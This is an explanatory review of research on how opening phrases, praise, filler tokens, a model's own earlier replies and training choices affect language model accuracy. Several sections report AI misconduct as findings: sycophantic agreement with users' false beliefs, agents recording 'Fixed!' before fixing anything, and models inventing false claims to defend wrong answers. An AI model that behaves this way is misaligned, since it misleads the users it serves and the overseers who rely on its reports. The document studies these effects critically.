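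The reply made a much larger difference on the last-letter task. Accuracy was 60.8% with the role instruction alone and 84.2% with an added reply that described the task and offered help. Three friendly replies that did not mention the task, such as "Certainly! Feel free to share any details", gave 69.4%, 75.6% and 72.4%. Gains of 9 to 15 points on 500 problems are too large to be noise, so pleasant words attributed to the model apparently improved its answers.

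None of the conditions used a curt reply such as "Ready", so the friendliness itself may not have been what helped. The extra round also put the question in its own message, separate from the long role instruction, which alone might have changed how ChatGPT answered.

The choice of role gives another reason to doubt that signs of expertise explain the results. Each role had its own supplied reply.

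| Role | AQuA | SVAMP |
|---|---|---|
| None | 53.5% | 75.3% |
| Mathematics teacher | 63.8% | 83.8% |
| Mathematician | 60.2% | 82.3% |
| Police officer | 59.8% | 82.3% |
| Farmer | 59.8% | 82.2% |
| Careless student | 51.6% | 68.7% |
| "Math rookie" | 45.3% | 72.9% |

ChatGPT did almost as well in the roles of police officer and farmer as in the role of mathematician. It did worse as the rookie than with no role, but the prompt described the rookie as always making mistakes, and the supplied reply warned the user of "silly mistakes and misunderstandings". ChatGPT may just have been following instructions, as with the weak pupils in the role experiments.

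The study's other models, also from 2023, gained much less on the last-letter task. Accuracy rose from 18.8% to 25.8% for the largest Llama 2 chat model and from 2.2% to 5.2% for Vicuna-33B. If the benefit comes mainly from prompting the model to write out its steps, it should shrink in newer models that do so without prompting. Kim and colleagues found that Llama 3 8B gained nothing from a persona on this task, which fits that prediction, but they used a different method.

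### A reminder to start work

*A Model Can Help Itself* (Li, Zhao and colleagues, 2025) is mainly about training a model on its own answers, but an appendix reports a small test that compares openings that announce the task with openings that begin the work. The researchers gave the original model, Qwen2.5-Math-7B, different openings for 107 mathematics problems and measured how often it reached the right answer.

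| Opening | Accuracy |
|---|---|
| None | 57.83% |
| Fixed 19-token reminder to start the task | 55.37% |
| The original model's own reasoning, up to 128 tokens | 55.37% |
| The self-trained model's reasoning, cut to the same length as the original model's | 68.46% |

The reminder changed accuracy by −2.45 points (95% interval −8.76 to 3.97). The test showed no benefit, but it was too small to rule out a gain of about 4 points or a loss of about 9.

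The self-trained model's reasoning beat the reminder by 13.08 points (interval 7.71 to 18.69). The gain came from the quality of the reasoning already in the reply. Its length, usually much more than 19 tokens, is not a good explanation, because the original model's own reasoning was just as long and did no better than the reminder.

Most of the difference between the two models' reasoning came from 19 problems on which the original model's opening was unusually short. In 18 of these, the model was already about to give an answer, and the researchers cut the text just before it. When the model continued from there, it was right 17% of the time, compared with 87% when it continued from the self-trained model's reasoning. On the other 88 problems, accuracy was 64% and 65% with the two kinds of opening. Openings that led quickly to an answer therefore reduced accuracy far more than polite but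 empty ones probably would.

### Filler tokens and repeated questions

To test whether extra tokens help regardless of their meaning, researchers put filler, such as a row of dots or a list of numbers, between the question and the answer. The model must answer as soon as the filler ends, without reasoning in words.

*Let's Think Dot by Dot* (2024) reports that two early chatbots, Claude 2 and GPT-3.5, did equally well on common tests with and without filler tokens. In the 2025 forum post *Recent LLMs can use filler tokens or problem repeats*, Ryan Greenblatt reports that filler raised the accuracy of a newer model, Claude Opus 4.5, from 45% to 51% on relatively easy competition problems.

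Baherwani and colleagues gave their 13 models a count from 1 to 100 as filler, after ten solved examples that contained the same count. The models answered 1,000 problems with chains of arithmetic operations and 1,000 multiplications of two four-digit numbers.

| Model | Arithmetic, no filler | Arithmetic, filler | Multiplication, no filler | Multiplication, filler |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5 | 45.8% | 57.0% | 71.8% | 81.8% |
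| Gemini 3 Flash | 51.0% | 61.7% | 96.0% | 97.0% |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 34.5% | 32.7% | 70.6% | 77.9% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 23.4% | 22.8% | 92.0% | 95.1% |
| Qwen3-235B | 11.0% | 9.7% | 69.6% | 69.2% |
| GLM-5 | 11.9% | 13.4% | 42.2% | 39.2% |

Claude Opus 4.6 had the largest gain in the study, from 61.7% to 91.7% on arithmetic, but it was one of the models that did not accept supplied text. The reported margins of error imply that its score with filler comes from about 80 replies and its score without filler from about 400. The replies that qualified for inclusion may have been to easier problems, so the 30-point gain is not reliable.

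In *Reading Between the Dots*, Brauer, Mayrink Verdun and Marks (2026) found larger effects on some tasks. On questions that combined a fact and a sum, such as the age at which Mozart died plus 93, DeepSeek V3's accuracy rose from 54% to about 72% with 100 to 500 filler tokens. On small systems of equations, it rose from 31% to 61%. Ordered sequences such as "1 2 3" worked about as well as dots, but scrambled sequences worked less well. Filler before the question did not help, presumably because the network had not yet processed the question.

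Accuracy also rose when the model wrote the filler itself. Kimi K2.5 improved from 28.7% on the equations to 39.2% when it wrote 25 dots, and to 45.8% when it counted to 25. The researchers counted only the 71% of attempts in which it produced the filler as requested, so selection may have affected these results too.

Greenblatt also found improvements from repeating the question. Repetition has an advantage over dots because the network processes the beginning of the first copy before receiving the end, but can draw on the complete question at every word of the second copy.

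The wording of filler can also affect accuracy, so filler is an imperfect measure of extra computation. Baherwani and colleagues tested 17 kinds of filler on multiplication with Qwen3-235B. Some of the kinds that reduced accuracy most with no solved examples improved it most with five or ten. With Qwen3.5-397B, lists of animals, fruits or colours cut accuracy from about 90% to almost zero, because the model wrote long answers instead of short ones. In another test, filler still helped Qwen3-235B when the researchers prevented the filler tokens from drawing on any earlier text, including the question, so computation about the question cannot explain that gain.

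*Expanding Computation Spaces of LLMs at Inference Time* (2025) found gains of up to 12.4 points on two multiple-choice exams, mostly with smaller models. The 12.4-point gain was the best result among many combinations of model, token and length, so the typical gain is probably smaller.

Opening an ordinary reply with "Great question!" should improve the answer very little. The phrase sits between the question and the answer, where filler can help, but it is only four tokens long. The gains from filler come mostly from 25 tokens or more, in models that were not allowed to write out their reasoning.

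### "Wait, that's not right"

A phrase like "Wait, that's not right" often comes before a correction, but that doesn't show that the phrase causes the correction.

McKenzie, Pepper and colleagues (2026) studied such interruptions by steering models off topic in *Endogenous Resistance to Activation Steering in Language Models*. Steering means adding a vector to a model's internal activity to strengthen a behaviour or, in this case, a subject. When the researchers asked Llama-3.3-70B about probability and steered it towards body positions, it wrote about standing and sitting, then wrote "Wait, I made a mistake!" and gave a reasonable explanation of probability. Another model scored the first attempt 0 out of 100 and the second 75.

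Llama-3.3-70B started again in 7.4% of steered replies, and the new attempt was better in about half of these. The four smaller models started again in at most 1.2% of replies. None of the models did so in 7,892 replies without steering.

To find out what caused the interruptions, the researchers took the first 500 to 2,000 characters of off-topic replies and had Llama-3.3-70B continue from them with steering turned off. The model interrupted itself in 7% to 13.5% of replies, and about 95% of those corrections succeeded. In matched replies with steering on, it interrupted itself in only 2% to 3%, and about half of the corrections succeeded. Off-topic text was therefore enough to make the model stop and start again, but the new attempt was much more likely to succeed with steering off.

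The supplied text contained the mistake but not the words "Wait, that's not right", so this experiment does not directly measure the phrase's effect. Two other results suggest that the phrase alone has limited effect. When told to get back on track if it noticed itself going off topic, Llama-3.3-70B restarted in 31.7% of replies instead of 7.4%, but the share of restarts that improved the reply stayed about the same. A smaller model, Llama-3.1-8B, also restarted more often after being trained on examples of self-correction, but its restarts were no more successful.

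Another comparison is more favourable to the phrase. With steering on, Llama-3.3-70B's continuations scored 8.7 for relevance with no supplied text and 30.4 after a passage of ordinary on-topic text. The text it had written after correcting itself scored 54.5. McKenzie and colleagues suggest, among other possible explanations, that the model's own corrective words may give it better context than generic text. But the comparison is probably biased towards the self-corrected replies, because the study's definition of successful resistance includes only replies that the correction had already improved.

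A direct test would add "Wait, that's not right" after both correct and incorrect work. The phrase might help the model fix errors but also make it abandon correct answers, so measuring only the fixes would exaggerate its value.

### Enthusiasm and praise

None of these experiments used an opening that praised the user or the question. The automated search that found "Take a deep breath" also produced some very enthusiastic openings for other tasks, which are closer to praise than most. On film recommendations, PaLM 2-L scored 88.0% after a long, enthusiastic opening that included the phrase "an exceptional cinematic experience", 88.4% after "The best film:" and 90.8% after a dry description of how to compare films.

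On a task about funny misspellings of names, the model scored 86.8% after an opening that promised "a side-splittingly funny time", 83.6% after "Answer for ruin:" and 88.0% after a plain question asking for the funniest pun. Each task had at most 250 questions, so the standard errors on these scores are at least 2 points. Each opening came from a different proposing model and was the best that model had found. The results show that a high score didn't require enthusiasm, but not what enthusiasm would add to an otherwise identical opening.

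A proper test of whether praise affects answer quality could have an open-weight model answer each question three times, once starting with "Great question!", once with a neutral phrase of the same length, and once with no supplied opening. If the model is right 80% of the time, the test would need about 25,000 independent answers in each condition to have an 80% chance of detecting a change of one percentage point. Using the same questions in every condition would reduce that number.

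The models in the experiments above either had no reasoning trace or had it switched off, so the supplied words came before all or most of the work of answering. With a reasoning model, the experimenter should insert the praise after the trace, at the start of the visible reply, where it would probably have less effect.

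## How a model's own earlier answers and mistakes affect later ones

A chatbot's earlier replies stay in the context when it writes the next one. In a long conversation, most of this text has more substance than phrases like "Great question!" and includes answers, calculations and claims about what the chatbot has done. Researchers have edited this text and found that the changes can have large effects on later answers.

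### Errors in a running total

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) used a task that requires almost no knowledge or planning. The prompt listed 100 common five-letter words, each with a number between −99 and 99. In each turn the user named one word, and the model had to add its number to a running total and reply with only the new total.

All but the smallest models were almost always right on the first turn. A model that stayed 99% accurate on every turn would have a 0.99ᵗ chance of completing *t* turns without a mistake, which drops below one half after 69 turns. Qwen3-32B, the best of the seven models in this test, dropped below one half within 15 turns. Accuracy on individual turns therefore fell as the task went on.

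Either the growing length of the text or the model's own mistakes could have caused this. To separate the two, the researchers replaced the model's earlier replies with their own totals, varied the share that were wrong, and measured the model's accuracy at turn 100. A reply counted as correct if it added the right number to the previous total, even if that total was wrong, so one early mistake did not automatically make every later reply count as wrong.

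Length alone somewhat reduced accuracy between the first turn and turn 100, even when the history had no errors. Accuracy at turn 100 fell further as the share of wrong totals in the history rose. Larger models handled length better, and three with more than 200 billion parameters were almost perfect at turn 100 after a correct history. But their accuracy also fell steadily as the researchers added errors. Sinha and colleagues suggest that larger models are better at producing a likely continuation of their context, and that after many mistakes a likely continuation is another mistake.

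This result is better evidence for author inference than the experiments with buggy code, because each turn needed a different number and so the model had no particular mistake to copy. But the model might also infer from a long run of wrong totals that its replies don't have to be accurate sums, which is an inference about the task rather than the author.

Qwen3 models that reasoned before replying avoided this problem, with accuracy at turn 100 staying about the same even when every earlier total was wrong. Their reasoning traces did not refer back to the earlier answers, and the software had removed the earlier traces from the history. Asking ordinary models to think step by step or to recheck the previous total did not prevent the decline. Limiting the history to the most recent turns helped, but that only works when each step depends on little more than the one before.

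### Wrong solutions to the same problem

Reasoning gives less protection when the context contains a wrong solution to the problem the model is solving. In *Contextual Drag*, Cheng, Zhu and colleagues (2026) tested 11 reasoning models on mathematics, science, code and puzzles. They added one or two wrong solutions written by strong open-weight models to each prompt, and told the model to check these drafts before writing its own solution. This table shows accuracy for six of the models on 21 problems from HMMT 2025, a mathematics competition, with 16 attempts at each problem.

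| Model | No draft | One wrong draft | Two wrong drafts |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3 Pro | 99.4% | 99.4% | 98.2% |
| GPT-5 | 91.1% | 84.8% | 85.7% |
| Nemotron-32B | 80.4% | 65.5% | 64.6% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | 61.0% | 48.5% | 49.1% |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 58.6% | 20.5% | 24.7% |
| Qwen3-32B | 49.7% | 36.9% | 41.4% |

Most open-weight models lost 10 to 20 points on the mathematics problems, but the strongest models lost much less. The researchers had selected problems that the models writing the drafts solved only some of the time, so losses on an ordinary mix of easy and hard problems would probably be smaller.

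On most tests, telling the model that the draft was wrong did not remove the loss. Cheng and colleagues also examined replies in which the model itself had correctly judged the draft to be wrong. In these, the Nemotron models partly recovered and sometimes did better than with no draft, but GPT-OSS-20B still did much worse. The comparison is rough because each model recognised the errors on a different set of problems.

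In the Game of 24, the player combines four numbers to make 24, and a program can compare the structure of different solutions. The models' new solutions were closer in structure to the wrong draft than solutions written without a draft were. This was generally true even when the model had rejected the draft. A model can apparently recognise that an answer is wrong and still follow the same approach.

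The drafts in these tests came from other models, but GPT-OSS-20B had similar trouble with its own. Its accuracy gradually fell when it repeatedly revised its previous attempt, but rose when the answer was chosen by majority vote among independent attempts.

The results probably differ because a reasoning model in the running-total experiment could ignore the column of wrong totals, whereas Cheng and colleagues' models had to examine a plausible argument for a wrong answer before they could start.

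### Repeating an earlier answer

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) tested seven open-weight models, with 2 to 9 billion parameters, on graduate-level science questions. They gave each model a conversation history in which the user kept asking the same question and the assistant kept giving the same wrong answer, picked at random from the wrong options. They then asked the question again and checked whether the model's next mistake matched the earlier one.

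After ten repetitions, more than 75% of each model's wrong choices matched the mistake in the history. The share ranged from 45% to 87% after two repetitions. Each question had three wrong options, so about a third of wrong choices would match by chance, which makes the weakest effect after two repetitions fairly modest. Ten identical answers in a row are also unusual in a real conversation, and the model may be continuing the pattern.

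Correct earlier answers can influence a model in the same way. The researchers gave Claude Sonnet 4.6 five programming problems, each with a working solution presented as the model's own reply in five earlier turns. On three of the problems, the model then wrote the same program in all 50 attempts. Without that history, it had written between 3 and 27 different programs. If a model copies correct answers as readily as wrong ones, repeating its mistakes doesn't necessarily mean it is imitating a careless author.

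The experiment most relevant to "You're right" asked Claude Sonnet 4.6, GPT-4.1 and Gemini 2.5 Pro about 56 controversial claims, such as whether employers should be allowed to track their employees. The models usually took the same side on a claim each time, and chose the other in less than 5% of replies. That share rose to 18% when the user expressed the opposite view, and to 28% when that view appeared as the model's own earlier reply. When a model agrees with a user's claim, the claim becomes part of the model's earlier replies, and may then influence later answers more than it did as the user's opinion.

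### Answering first and defending the answer

A model can also commit to an answer early in a single reply. In *How Language Model Hallucinations Can Snowball*, Zhang, Press and colleagues (2023) asked ChatGPT and GPT-4 1,500 yes-or-no questions that take several steps to work out, such as whether a number is prime, whether a senator from a given state attended a given college, and whether a series of flights connects two cities. The first token was "Yes" or "No" in 98% of ChatGPT's replies and 96% of GPT-4's. Their average accuracy was only 40% and 17%, respectively.

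The models answered yes or no before writing any working. If that answer was wrong, the explanation that followed still supported it. GPT-4 wrote that 9677 is not prime and gave 13 × 745 as its factors, although that product is 9685. In a new session, GPT-4 correctly answered that 13 is not a factor of 9677. In such separate checks, ChatGPT rejected 67% of the false claims it had made to support wrong answers, and GPT-4 rejected 87%. Zhang and colleagues call this snowballing, because one mistake leads to others that the model would not otherwise make.

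Within each of the three sets, every question had the same correct answer, so a general tendency to say "No" about prime numbers could have produced very low accuracy. The researchers also did not test whether supplying the opposite first word would change the explanation.

Adding "Let's think step by step" to the question moved the answer to the end of the reply. Errors disappeared on the senator questions and fell to at most 10% on prime numbers and 30% on flights. Some of this improvement must have come from the working itself, not just from giving the answer later. When the models still reached a wrong answer, their working nearly always contained a false claim that they could identify as false in a separate session. An early error in the working can therefore have much the same effect as an early "No".

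Reasoning models now do this work in their reasoning trace by default, so a visible "Yes" or "No" no longer has to be a guess. But they can still commit to a wrong answer inside the trace.

### Where agreement begins

To find out where in a trace a model starts to agree with a mistaken user, Duszenko (2026), in *Sycophantic Anchors*, cut traces off after each sentence and had the model finish them 20 times. Let *A*ₖ be the share of those completions that reached the correct answer when the model continued from the first *k* sentences. The importance of sentence *k* is then

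$$\mathrm{Imp}(s_k) = A_{k-1} - A_k.$$

If 80% of completions are correct without the sentence and 20% are correct with it, its importance is 0.6. Duszenko called a sentence a sycophantic anchor if its importance was at least 0.5.

The four models had between 1.5 and 8 billion parameters and answered school science questions that they usually got right when asked neutrally. Adding just "I think it's X" rarely made the models agree with a wrong answer, so Duszenko wrote conversations in which the user first expressed uncertainty or described a personal connection to the subject, and then suggested a wrong answer.

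In one example, the user said that a tsunami had destroyed their grandmother's village, then suggested that movements at the edges of tectonic plates cause "tidal waves and sedimentation". The correct answer was earthquakes and volcanoes. The model at first favoured the correct answer by about 220 to 1. The fifth sentence of its reasoning mentioned the village and leaned towards the user's answer, and the odds became about 11 to 1 against the correct answer.

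In the model that Duszenko studied most closely, an 8-billion-parameter version of Llama, these anchors were most common between 5% and 15% of the way through the trace. They contained the word "user" ten times as often as sentences that committed the model to correct answers. Those sentences used more scientific terms. The most common type of anchor, at 41%, was a plausible but false argument for the user's answer.

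Duszenko also trained simple classifiers to predict from a model's internal activity whether it was about to commit to the user's answer. They were 55% to 68% accurate at the end of the prompt, where guessing would give 50%, and 73% to 78% accurate at the anchor. Duszenko concludes that agreement builds up during reasoning and is not settled by the prompt. The higher figures at the end of the prompt suggest that some models' internal activity already weakly predicted agreement at that point.

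The general location of the anchors is more credible than their exact number, which is suspiciously high. Duszenko found 1,462 in 509 traces, almost three per trace. Accuracy can fall by 50 points only twice in one trace unless it recovers in between, so either it must have often recovered and fallen again, or some of the labels must be wrong.

If larger reasoning models behave in the same way, a "You're right" in the visible answer usually comes after the model has decided to agree, so deleting it would not correct the wrong answer. A model that answers without a reasoning trace writes "You're right" before working out the answer, so the phrase could act like the early "No" in Zhang and colleagues' experiment. None of these researchers inserted the phrase itself, so they did not measure its separate effect.

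### Removing earlier replies

If a model's earlier replies often mislead it, removing them should sometimes help. Huang, Choshen and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs Benefit From Their Own Words?*, tested this on real conversations with four models, including GPT-5.2, by keeping the user's messages and replacing every earlier reply with "[Response provided]". GPT-5 then compared the model's next reply with one based on the full history.

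Replies written without the earlier replies in the history stayed on topic about as often, but GPT-5 rated their quality somewhat lower. Quality was often comparable when the history contained the tested model's own replies instead of the original chatbot's and, in a separate variation, when GPT-5 saw only the user's messages while judging. Replacing each earlier reply with a one-sentence summary gave better results than removing it, and often better results than keeping the full text.

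About 36% of the user's later requests made sense without the conversation history. When a request depended on an earlier reply, such as one to replace the second reference in a list, removing that reply took away necessary information.

The full history also caused errors. Huang and colleagues estimated that material from earlier replies damaged 14% of GPT-5.2's later ones. In one conversation, a user asked for code that grouped data by a different method, and the new code wrongly kept a setting from the old method. When the researchers replaced the earlier replies with unrelated text of the same length, the judge found no such errors in the 96 cases they retested. This is unsurprising, because a setting can't carry over from a reply that has been removed. The researchers also apparently did not regenerate the replies with the original history to see how many errors would have disappeared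 by chance.

*What if LLMs Ate Their Words* (Li, Li and colleagues, 2026) tested models on objectively scored tasks that the user revealed a little at a time, which can lead models to answer before they have all the details. The researchers replayed 2,973 conversations with every earlier model reply changed to "Acknowledged." Final scores rose by an average of 2.7 points out of 100.

Next they changed one reply at a time in 237 conversations where the model had done worse than when it received the whole task at once. Most changes made no difference to the final score, but 64% of the conversations had at least one reply whose removal helped. That percentage probably overstates the harm. They had about six chances per conversation to find an improvement, and they had chosen conversations with poor results, so some improvements could be luck.

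### When a clean history is false

Deleting a mistake from a model's history can do harm if the mistake's effects remain. For example, deleting the record of a coding agent writing a faulty file does not repair the file. Pakhomov, Pang and colleagues (2026), in *Cleaning an Agent's History Hurts When the World Still Holds the Error*, tested this with GPT-5.5 and Claude Sonnet 5. They stopped agents partway through tasks such as filling in a weekly plan, at 319 points where the agent had entered a wrong value. The two models then continued from each point with different versions of the history. The wrong value stayed in the plan every time.

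| History | Share of the next entries the model got right |
|---|---|
| Original, with the mistake | 50.1% |
| Rewritten to show that the agent had entered the correct value | 43.7% |
| Original, plus a note with no useful content | 50.6% |
| Original, plus a note identifying the mistake and giving the correct value | 65.8% |

The rewritten history contained the correct value, so a model that only copied what it saw should have done better with it than with the original. The model did worse, probably in part because the rewritten history suggested that nothing was left to fix. Unlike the rewritten history, the truthful note came as a user's message and told the model that there was still work to do, so the experiment does not show that truthfulness alone caused the gain.

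A second experiment used AppWorld, a simulated set of everyday apps, and varied both whether a database change had really happened and whether a message said it had succeeded or failed. True messages led to more completed tasks than false ones. When the change had not happened, 28% of tasks were completed after a success message and 45% after a failure message. When it had happened, the shares were 49% and 38%.

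These results suggest a risk when a coding agent writes "Fixed!" before it has fixed anything, because a later step may rely on that false record. Software that shortens long histories could create the same problem by leaving out a mistake that still needs fixing.

### How much carries over to praise

The harm in these experiments came mainly from text that the model could copy, follow or rely on. "You're right" is this kind of text when it accepts a false claim, but "Great question!" is not. Models represent praise and agreement along separate internal directions, but often write the two phrases together.

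Two of the experiments also tested text with almost no content. In a subset of their conversations, Li and colleagues replaced earlier replies with either a single "Acknowledged." or the word repeated to match the original's length. Scores rose by 6.9 points with the short version and 6.8 with the long one, so length made almost no difference. In the weekly-plan experiment, the empty note changed the result by 0.4 points (95% interval −1.4 to 2.3). A similar note in AppWorld raised Claude Sonnet 5's score by 6.7 points (2.4 to 12.1), so text without useful content can still affect scores. However, Pakhomov and colleagues put their notes in the user's messages, not in the model's own replies.

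The running-total experiment is the best reason to think that praise might still matter, because it gave the model no answer it could copy. But praise is not direct evidence of the quality of the work, as wrong sums are, and even wrong sums did not affect the models that reasoned before answering.

The form of a model's earlier replies can affect its later ones even when their content does not. Sinha and colleagues found that models told to think step by step stopped doing so after a few turns if their earlier replies contained only answers. A habitual opening, such as praise, could do similar harm if the model usually followed it with a quick answer and no working. To test this, researchers could add praise to the start of every earlier reply in a long conversation, leave the rest unchanged, and measure the accuracy of the next answer and how much working the model writes.

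## Training with and without opening phrases

A company that wants fewer flattering openings can train its model not to write them. Unlike supplying the first words of a reply, training changes the model's weights, which also produce the rest of the reply. Researchers can measure the effect by training copies of the same model on the same answers, with and without opening phrases, and comparing their accuracy.

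### Deleting "Certainly!" from the training data

Developers often use one language model to write example answers for training another. These answers tend to begin with phrases such as "Certainly! Here's a revised, well-reasoned explanation", which developers usually delete before training. In *How Does Prefix Matter in Reasoning Model Tuning?*, Tomar, Nakov and Wang (2026) list 17 projects that cleaned their data in similar ways and ask whether the deleted phrases were useful.

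The mathematics test used 1,000 problems from GSM8K, with solutions that GPT-4.1 had rewritten as step-by-step reasoning with no opening phrase. Four versions of this data had one of five phrases, picked at random, added to 0%, 25%, 50% or 100% of the examples. A separate copy of each of three small reasoning models, which had already learned from the outputs of DeepSeek-R1, was trained on each version. Each copy then answered 300 new GSM8K problems and 300 harder problems from Math500.

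| Model | GSM8K, no phrases | GSM8K, phrases in all examples | Math500, no phrases | Math500, phrases in all examples |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8B | 65.67% | 72.33% | 70.67% | 69.67% |
| 7B | 87.67% | 88.00% | 78.33% | 78.67% |
| 1.5B | 55.00% | 51.67% | 48.67% | 46.33% |

The paper's headline gain of 7% on GSM8K comes from the 8B model. If a model has probability *p* of answering each of *n* questions correctly, the standard error of its score is

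$$\sqrt{\frac{p(1-p)}{n}},$$

which is about 2.7 percentage points for a score near 66% on 300 questions. The standard error of the difference between two such scores is about 3.8 points. The gain of 6.67 points is 1.8 times that, and chance would produce a difference at least this large about 8% of the time. Comparing the two copies question by question might give a more precise result, but the paper reports only totals.

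This gain is also the largest of 36 comparisons. Tomar and colleagues trained three models with phrases in three different shares of the examples, repeated this with a second set of phrases that included words like "revised", and tested every copy on GSM8K and Math500. All six 8B copies trained with phrases beat the copy trained without them on GSM8K. But all six were compared with that one copy, whose score may have been low by chance, and all six did worse than it on Math500. Across both tests and all three models, the copies trained with phrases in every example got 1,220 of 1,800 answers right, and the copies trained without phrases got 1,218.

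These standard errors don't include variation between training runs, and each condition had only one run. With the "revised" phrases, the 7B model scored 87.67%, 84.00%, 89.00% and 85.00% on GSM8K as the share of phrases rose from 0% to 100%. The score fell, rose and fell again, and noise is a simpler explanation for this than the rise to a peak and later fall that Tomar and colleagues describe.

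The losses on factual questions are harder to dismiss. On 200 multiple-choice questions from TruthfulQA, adding phrases to every training example lowered accuracy from 56.5% to 47.5% for the 8B model, from 43.5% to 39.0% for the 7B and from 31.5% to 23.5% for the 1.5B. The average loss is 7.2 points, with a standard error of roughly 2.8. Models trained with phrases in only some examples also scored below their baselines. But when the models wrote their own answers to TruthfulQA, the 7B gained 3.5 points while the others lost 3.5 and 2.5, so the harm may have been specific to the multiple-choice format. The coding results showed no clear pattern. On safety, phrases in every example raised the share of safe replies from the two larger models by 2 to 8 points on three of four tests.

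### Where the phrase went

There is some doubt about what this experiment tested. Tomar and colleagues argue that the phrases matter because they come at the start of the response. But their formula for building the training data is

$$\tilde{x}_i = s_i \,\Vert\, x_i,$$

where *s* is the phrase, *x* is the question and the bars mean joining the two together. This puts "Certainly!" before the question, as part of the prompt. If the formula is accurate, the experiment did not train the models to open their own replies with the phrase.

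The training statistics also suggest that the models did not learn to write the opening phrases. The loss on a token is the negative logarithm of the probability the model gave it, so an unlikely token has a high loss. In the mathematics data, "Certainly" had an average loss of 12.60, compared with 2.07 for all tokens. Assuming natural logarithms, which are the usual choice, a loss of 12.60 corresponds to a probability of about one in 300,000. Four of the five phrases began with "Certainly!", so a model that had learned to open its replies with them would have given the word a probability of about 0.8, or a loss of 0.22. The average includes the early steps of training, but it is still far too high for models that had learned the phrases.

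Tomar and colleagues think the phrases help because they have high loss, and surprising tokens cause larger adjustments to the weights. But an adjustment that makes "Certainly" more likely does not necessarily improve a model's arithmetic. The phrases also included promises of "step-by-step" or "well-reasoned" explanations, so even a reliable gain would have been weak evidence about the effect of praise.

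### Labels that do change quality

Training can make a meaningless marker improve answers if the marker reliably appears before good ones. For a model that has learned the statistics of its training data, Bayes' rule gives

$$p(y \mid x, c) = p(y \mid x)\,\frac{p(c \mid x, y)}{p(c \mid x)},$$

where *x* is the question, *c* the opening and *y* the rest of the reply. The fraction is greater than 1 for answers that tend to follow the opening and less than 1 for the others. If an opening is equally common before good and bad answers, the fraction is always 1 and the opening has no effect.

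Tomar and colleagues assigned their opening phrases at random, so the models could not have learned from this training data to connect a phrase with a better answer, though they might have learned to do so in earlier training.

In *Pretraining Language Models with Human Preferences*, Korbak, Shi and colleagues (2023) deliberately trained small models to connect a marker with the kind of text that follows it. They trained the models from scratch, putting a "good" or "bad" marker before each sentence or line of the training text according to an automatic score, and then generated text by starting with the "good" marker. When the score measured offensive language, the average toxicity of the model's output was 0.0011, compared with 0.0141 for a model trained in the ordinary way. They also tried scores for personal information and Python style, but none of the scores measured whether the text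 was correct.

*Introspective X Training* (Cui, Lu and colleagues, 2026) used labels that should be more closely related to correctness. A language model rated each training document for writing style, expertise, educational value, accuracy and efficiency, and the researchers put one of five labels, from "low" to "high", at the start of the document. They trained a 7.5-billion-parameter model from scratch, labelling only the mathematics and code in its training data, and supplied a label again when testing it. The model scored 50.2% on GSM8K, up from 35.8% with ordinary training, and 53.9% on MATH, a set of competition problems, up from 42.2%.

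The improvement needed both training with labels and a label in the test. The wording of the label does not explain the improvement, because the researchers also tried the labels on the ordinary model. The extra information in training does not explain it either. In a related experiment that continued the training of an existing model, the model trained with labels did about as well as the ordinary one when both were tested without the label.

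This is strong evidence for the general idea behind the claim about openings, because it shows that a word or two that says nothing about a problem can raise accuracy by more than ten points if training has tied those words to quality. But the gains were much smaller when Cui and colleagues used the method in fine-tuning, the stage at which a chatbot learns its conversational habits. Average scores rose by 0.8 to 1.7 points on three sets of training data. The researchers suggest that developers have already removed most of the poor examples from such data, so there is less difference in quality for the labels to mark.

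A web address can work in a similar way. In *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training*, Gao, Wettig and colleagues (2025) put each document's web address in front of it for the first 90% of training and left the addresses out for the last 10%. They then tested the model on common-sense questions without worked examples. It scored 54.7% with no address, 60.9% when a trivia site's address came before the question, and 53.6% when the address was that of 4chan, a message board known for offensive posts.

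On a broader set of ten tasks, with worked examples and an address chosen to suit each task, the gain was only 0.5 points, from 56.7% to 57.2%. The same addresses raised an ordinary model's score from 55.7% to 55.8%. The difference between the two gains is too small to prove much, but the ordinary model's result is what we would expect if it had never learned to associate addresses with documents.

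Not all studies have found labels useful. *URLs Help, Topics Guide* (2025) reports that full web addresses made pretraining faster, while quality scores and topic labels made no noticeable difference. This may be compatible with Cui and colleagues' finding, since it concerns the speed of learning, whereas the gain in their experiment depended on supplying the label during the test. *When Does Metadata Conditioning (NOT) Work for Language Model Pre-Training?* (2025) used artificial languages and found that labels in training helped with long prompts but not short ones. The proposed explanation is that models trained with labels became worse at inferring a text's hidden features from a small amount of it.

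### When a useful label disappears

Removing a short label can also make a model's answers much worse. Gao and colleagues trained one model with an address in front of every document, then tested it without any. It scored 28.8% on a set of difficult school science questions, compared with 42.7% for a model that had never seen addresses. A model trained with addresses for the first 90% of training and without them for the last 10% scored 44.1%, so a fairly short period of training without addresses was enough to prevent the drop.

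If post-training accidentally taught a model to associate "Great question!" with good answers, blocking the phrase in software could do similar harm, and further training without the phrase would probably repair it. But a chatbot that praises nearly everyone has little opportunity to learn that association. None of these studies looked for it in a commercial chatbot, so it remains possible.

### Training a model to be warmer

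*Training language models to be warm can reduce accuracy and increase sycophancy* (Ibrahim, Hafner and Rocher, 2026) tested a change of tone much closer to the one users complain about. The researchers took chatbots' replies from real conversations with people and rewrote them to sound warmer, with more empathy, informality and validating language, while trying to keep the content the same. They then fine-tuned five models, including GPT-4o and two sizes of Llama, on the rewritten replies.

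The researchers compared the original and warm models on four tests. Training for warmth raised the error rate by 7.43 percentage points on average. The increase was 8.6 points on medical questions, 8.4 on common misconceptions, 5.4 on conspiracy theories and 4.9 on general knowledge. The paper's abstract gives a range of 10 to 30 points, which is higher than the average increase on any of the four tests.

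The gap between the warm and original models grew to 11 points when the user stated a false belief, such as that London is the capital of France. It was largest, at 11.9 points, when the user expressed sadness, and only 5.24 points when the user expressed admiration for the model.

The warm models did about as well as the originals on GSM8K and MMLU, except for the smallest Llama model, which lost 8.6 points on MMLU. So the training had not generally damaged the models' knowledge or ability to calculate. Ibrahim and colleagues suggest that it changed how the models balanced accuracy against other aims in open-ended conversation. Warm replies were also shorter, averaging 734 characters against 877, but adjusting for length reduced the rise in errors only slightly, to 6.99 points.

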